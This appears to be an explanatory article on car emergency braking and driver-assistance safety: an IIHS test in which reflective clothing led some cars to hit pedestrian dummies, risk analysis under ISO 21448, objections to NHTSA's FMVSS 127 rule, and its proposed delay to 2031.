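A vehicle that passes a standard night test may not respond as well to a pedestrian dressed differently from the test dummy. In an experiment IIHS published in January 2025, researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road. They dressed the dummy in black, white, or black with a reflective jacket or reflective strips, and varied the street lighting.

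The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of all runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective clothing, which makes a person much easier for a human driver to see, could make the Honda and the Mazda less likely to brake.

The experiment didn't establish why. Under headlights, the strips may have become so bright that they saturated the pixels around them, or the network may have failed to recognise a person's outline from bright bars on a dark background. The Forester's results show that a car on sale at the time could handle these conditions at 25 mph. The people most likely to stand on a highway at night, such as police officers, tow-truck drivers and road workers, often wear this kind of clothing, and cars approach them at more than twice that speed.

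### Low sun under ISO 21448

No set of track tests can include every outfit a pedestrian might wear and every sun angle, so some standards regulate how engineers look for hazards. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire or a failed chip. Sun glare can blind a camera that has no fault, so that hazard falls under ISO 21448.

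The standard calls a circumstance that sets off such a hazard a "triggering condition". Engineers must identify these conditions, estimate the risk, and change the design if the risk is too high. They must then test how the system behaves in the known conditions and in situations nobody thought of. After the cars go on sale, the engineers keep watching for conditions they missed.

In the analysis for low sun, the hazard might be a car that holds 65 mph as it approaches a stopped vehicle. The triggering condition would be a sun a few degrees above the road and nearly straight ahead, perhaps with salt on the windscreen. The design weakness would be that the camera loses part of the scene and the software treats the missing part as empty road.

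The next step is to estimate the risk. At the rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 3 million cars, each driving 100 highway hours a year, would meet a stopped vehicle in low sun 3,000 times a year. If the system misses half of these vehicles and the driver then fails to step in one time in ten, there would be 150 crashes a year. If the sun also dazzles the driver, who then fails three times in ten, there would be 450. An engineer who assumes the driver performs as well as in ordinary daylight would therefore underestimate the risk by two thirds.

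The team can then change the design, for example by adding a sensor, warning the driver earlier, or making the car slow down enough to stop within its detection range. If slowing prevents nine in ten of the crashes, 45 a year remain. The team would also have to check that the slower cars didn't cause too many rear-end collisions.

ISO 21448 doesn't settle whether 45 is acceptable. Developers set their own criteria and have to justify them, but outsiders seldom see the justification. The standard is useful mainly because it makes it hard for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. It also applies to poor specifications and foreseeable misuse, so the same analysis should cover a cruise control designed to ignore stationary cars and a driver who looks at a screen for four seconds out of five.

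### False braking, feasibility and the delay

Carmakers objected to parts of FMVSS 127 before NHTSA adopted it. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian warned that one of the tests would lead to more false braking. In that test, the car follows another at 50 mph, as little as 12 metres behind, and the leading car brakes. Mobileye called a gap that short unrealistic. NHTSA replied that false braking which creates an unreasonable risk is a defect, and that manufacturers are responsible for preventing it.

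That reply is legally correct but doesn't address the engineering objection that a system sensitive enough to pass will also brake more often when it doesn't need to. The standard includes only two tests for false braking, both at 50 mph in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Neither test includes a bridge or an overhead sign. Track tests also couldn't measure how often a car brakes falsely, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that it does so less than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles of driving without a single case.

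NHTSA cited its tests of six cars from the 2023 model year as evidence of feasibility. In the hardest version of the car-following test, one car avoided contact in all five runs and another in two of five. The first car's result shows that the task is possible, but not that the car can do it reliably, because a car that failed 45 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all five runs.

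Honda complained that testing at any speed or gap within a range, instead of at a few fixed values, creates endless combinations. NHTSA's case for using ranges was stronger because it had seen cars perform well at both ends of a range but inconsistently in the middle, as one would expect if engineers had tuned the software to the published test points.

Bosch asked NHTSA to write "stationary" instead of "stopped", because for some braking systems a "stopped" vehicle is one that the sensors first detected moving. This distinction bears directly on the Ford crashes. NHTSA kept "stopped" but noted that the dummy car is already standing still when the test begins. A system that responds only to vehicles it has detected moving would therefore fail the test.

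In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions against the rule, mostly to clarify its wording, and kept the 2029 deadline. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The case is on hold, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed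 as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and proposing a procedure to check that a car can detect a malfunction in its braking system and alert the driver.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the government is trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

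The test results support the industry's claim that the standard is hard to meet. They also show that new cars still struggle in two of the conditions present in both Ford crashes, which is the reason for having a standard. NHTSA could delay only the hardest tests and keep 2029 for the rest. Its original 2023 proposal was staged this way, with an extra year for some pedestrian tests. The agency estimates that two years of the full standard would save more than 700 lives, though fewer lives would be lost to a delay if manufacturers improved their cars anyway.

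### Speed limits for the automation

Emergency braking standards apply to all new cars, whether or not they can steer themselves. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB also asked for rules specific to partial driving automation. In letters from April 2026, the NTSB (2026) urged the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds "based on overall system capabilities". It asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held between the driver and the road.

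The speed recommendation would be difficult to apply, but it addresses the problem more directly than FMVSS 127 does. If a manufacturer can show reliable braking for stopped vehicles only up to 50 mph, a strict reading would limit the automation to 50 mph, which is dangerously slow on many interstates. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the car can brake from higher speeds or keep the system off those roads. The limit could also change with conditions, since a car that can stop for a broken-down vehicle from 70 mph at noon may be able to stop only from 45 mph when heading into a low sun.
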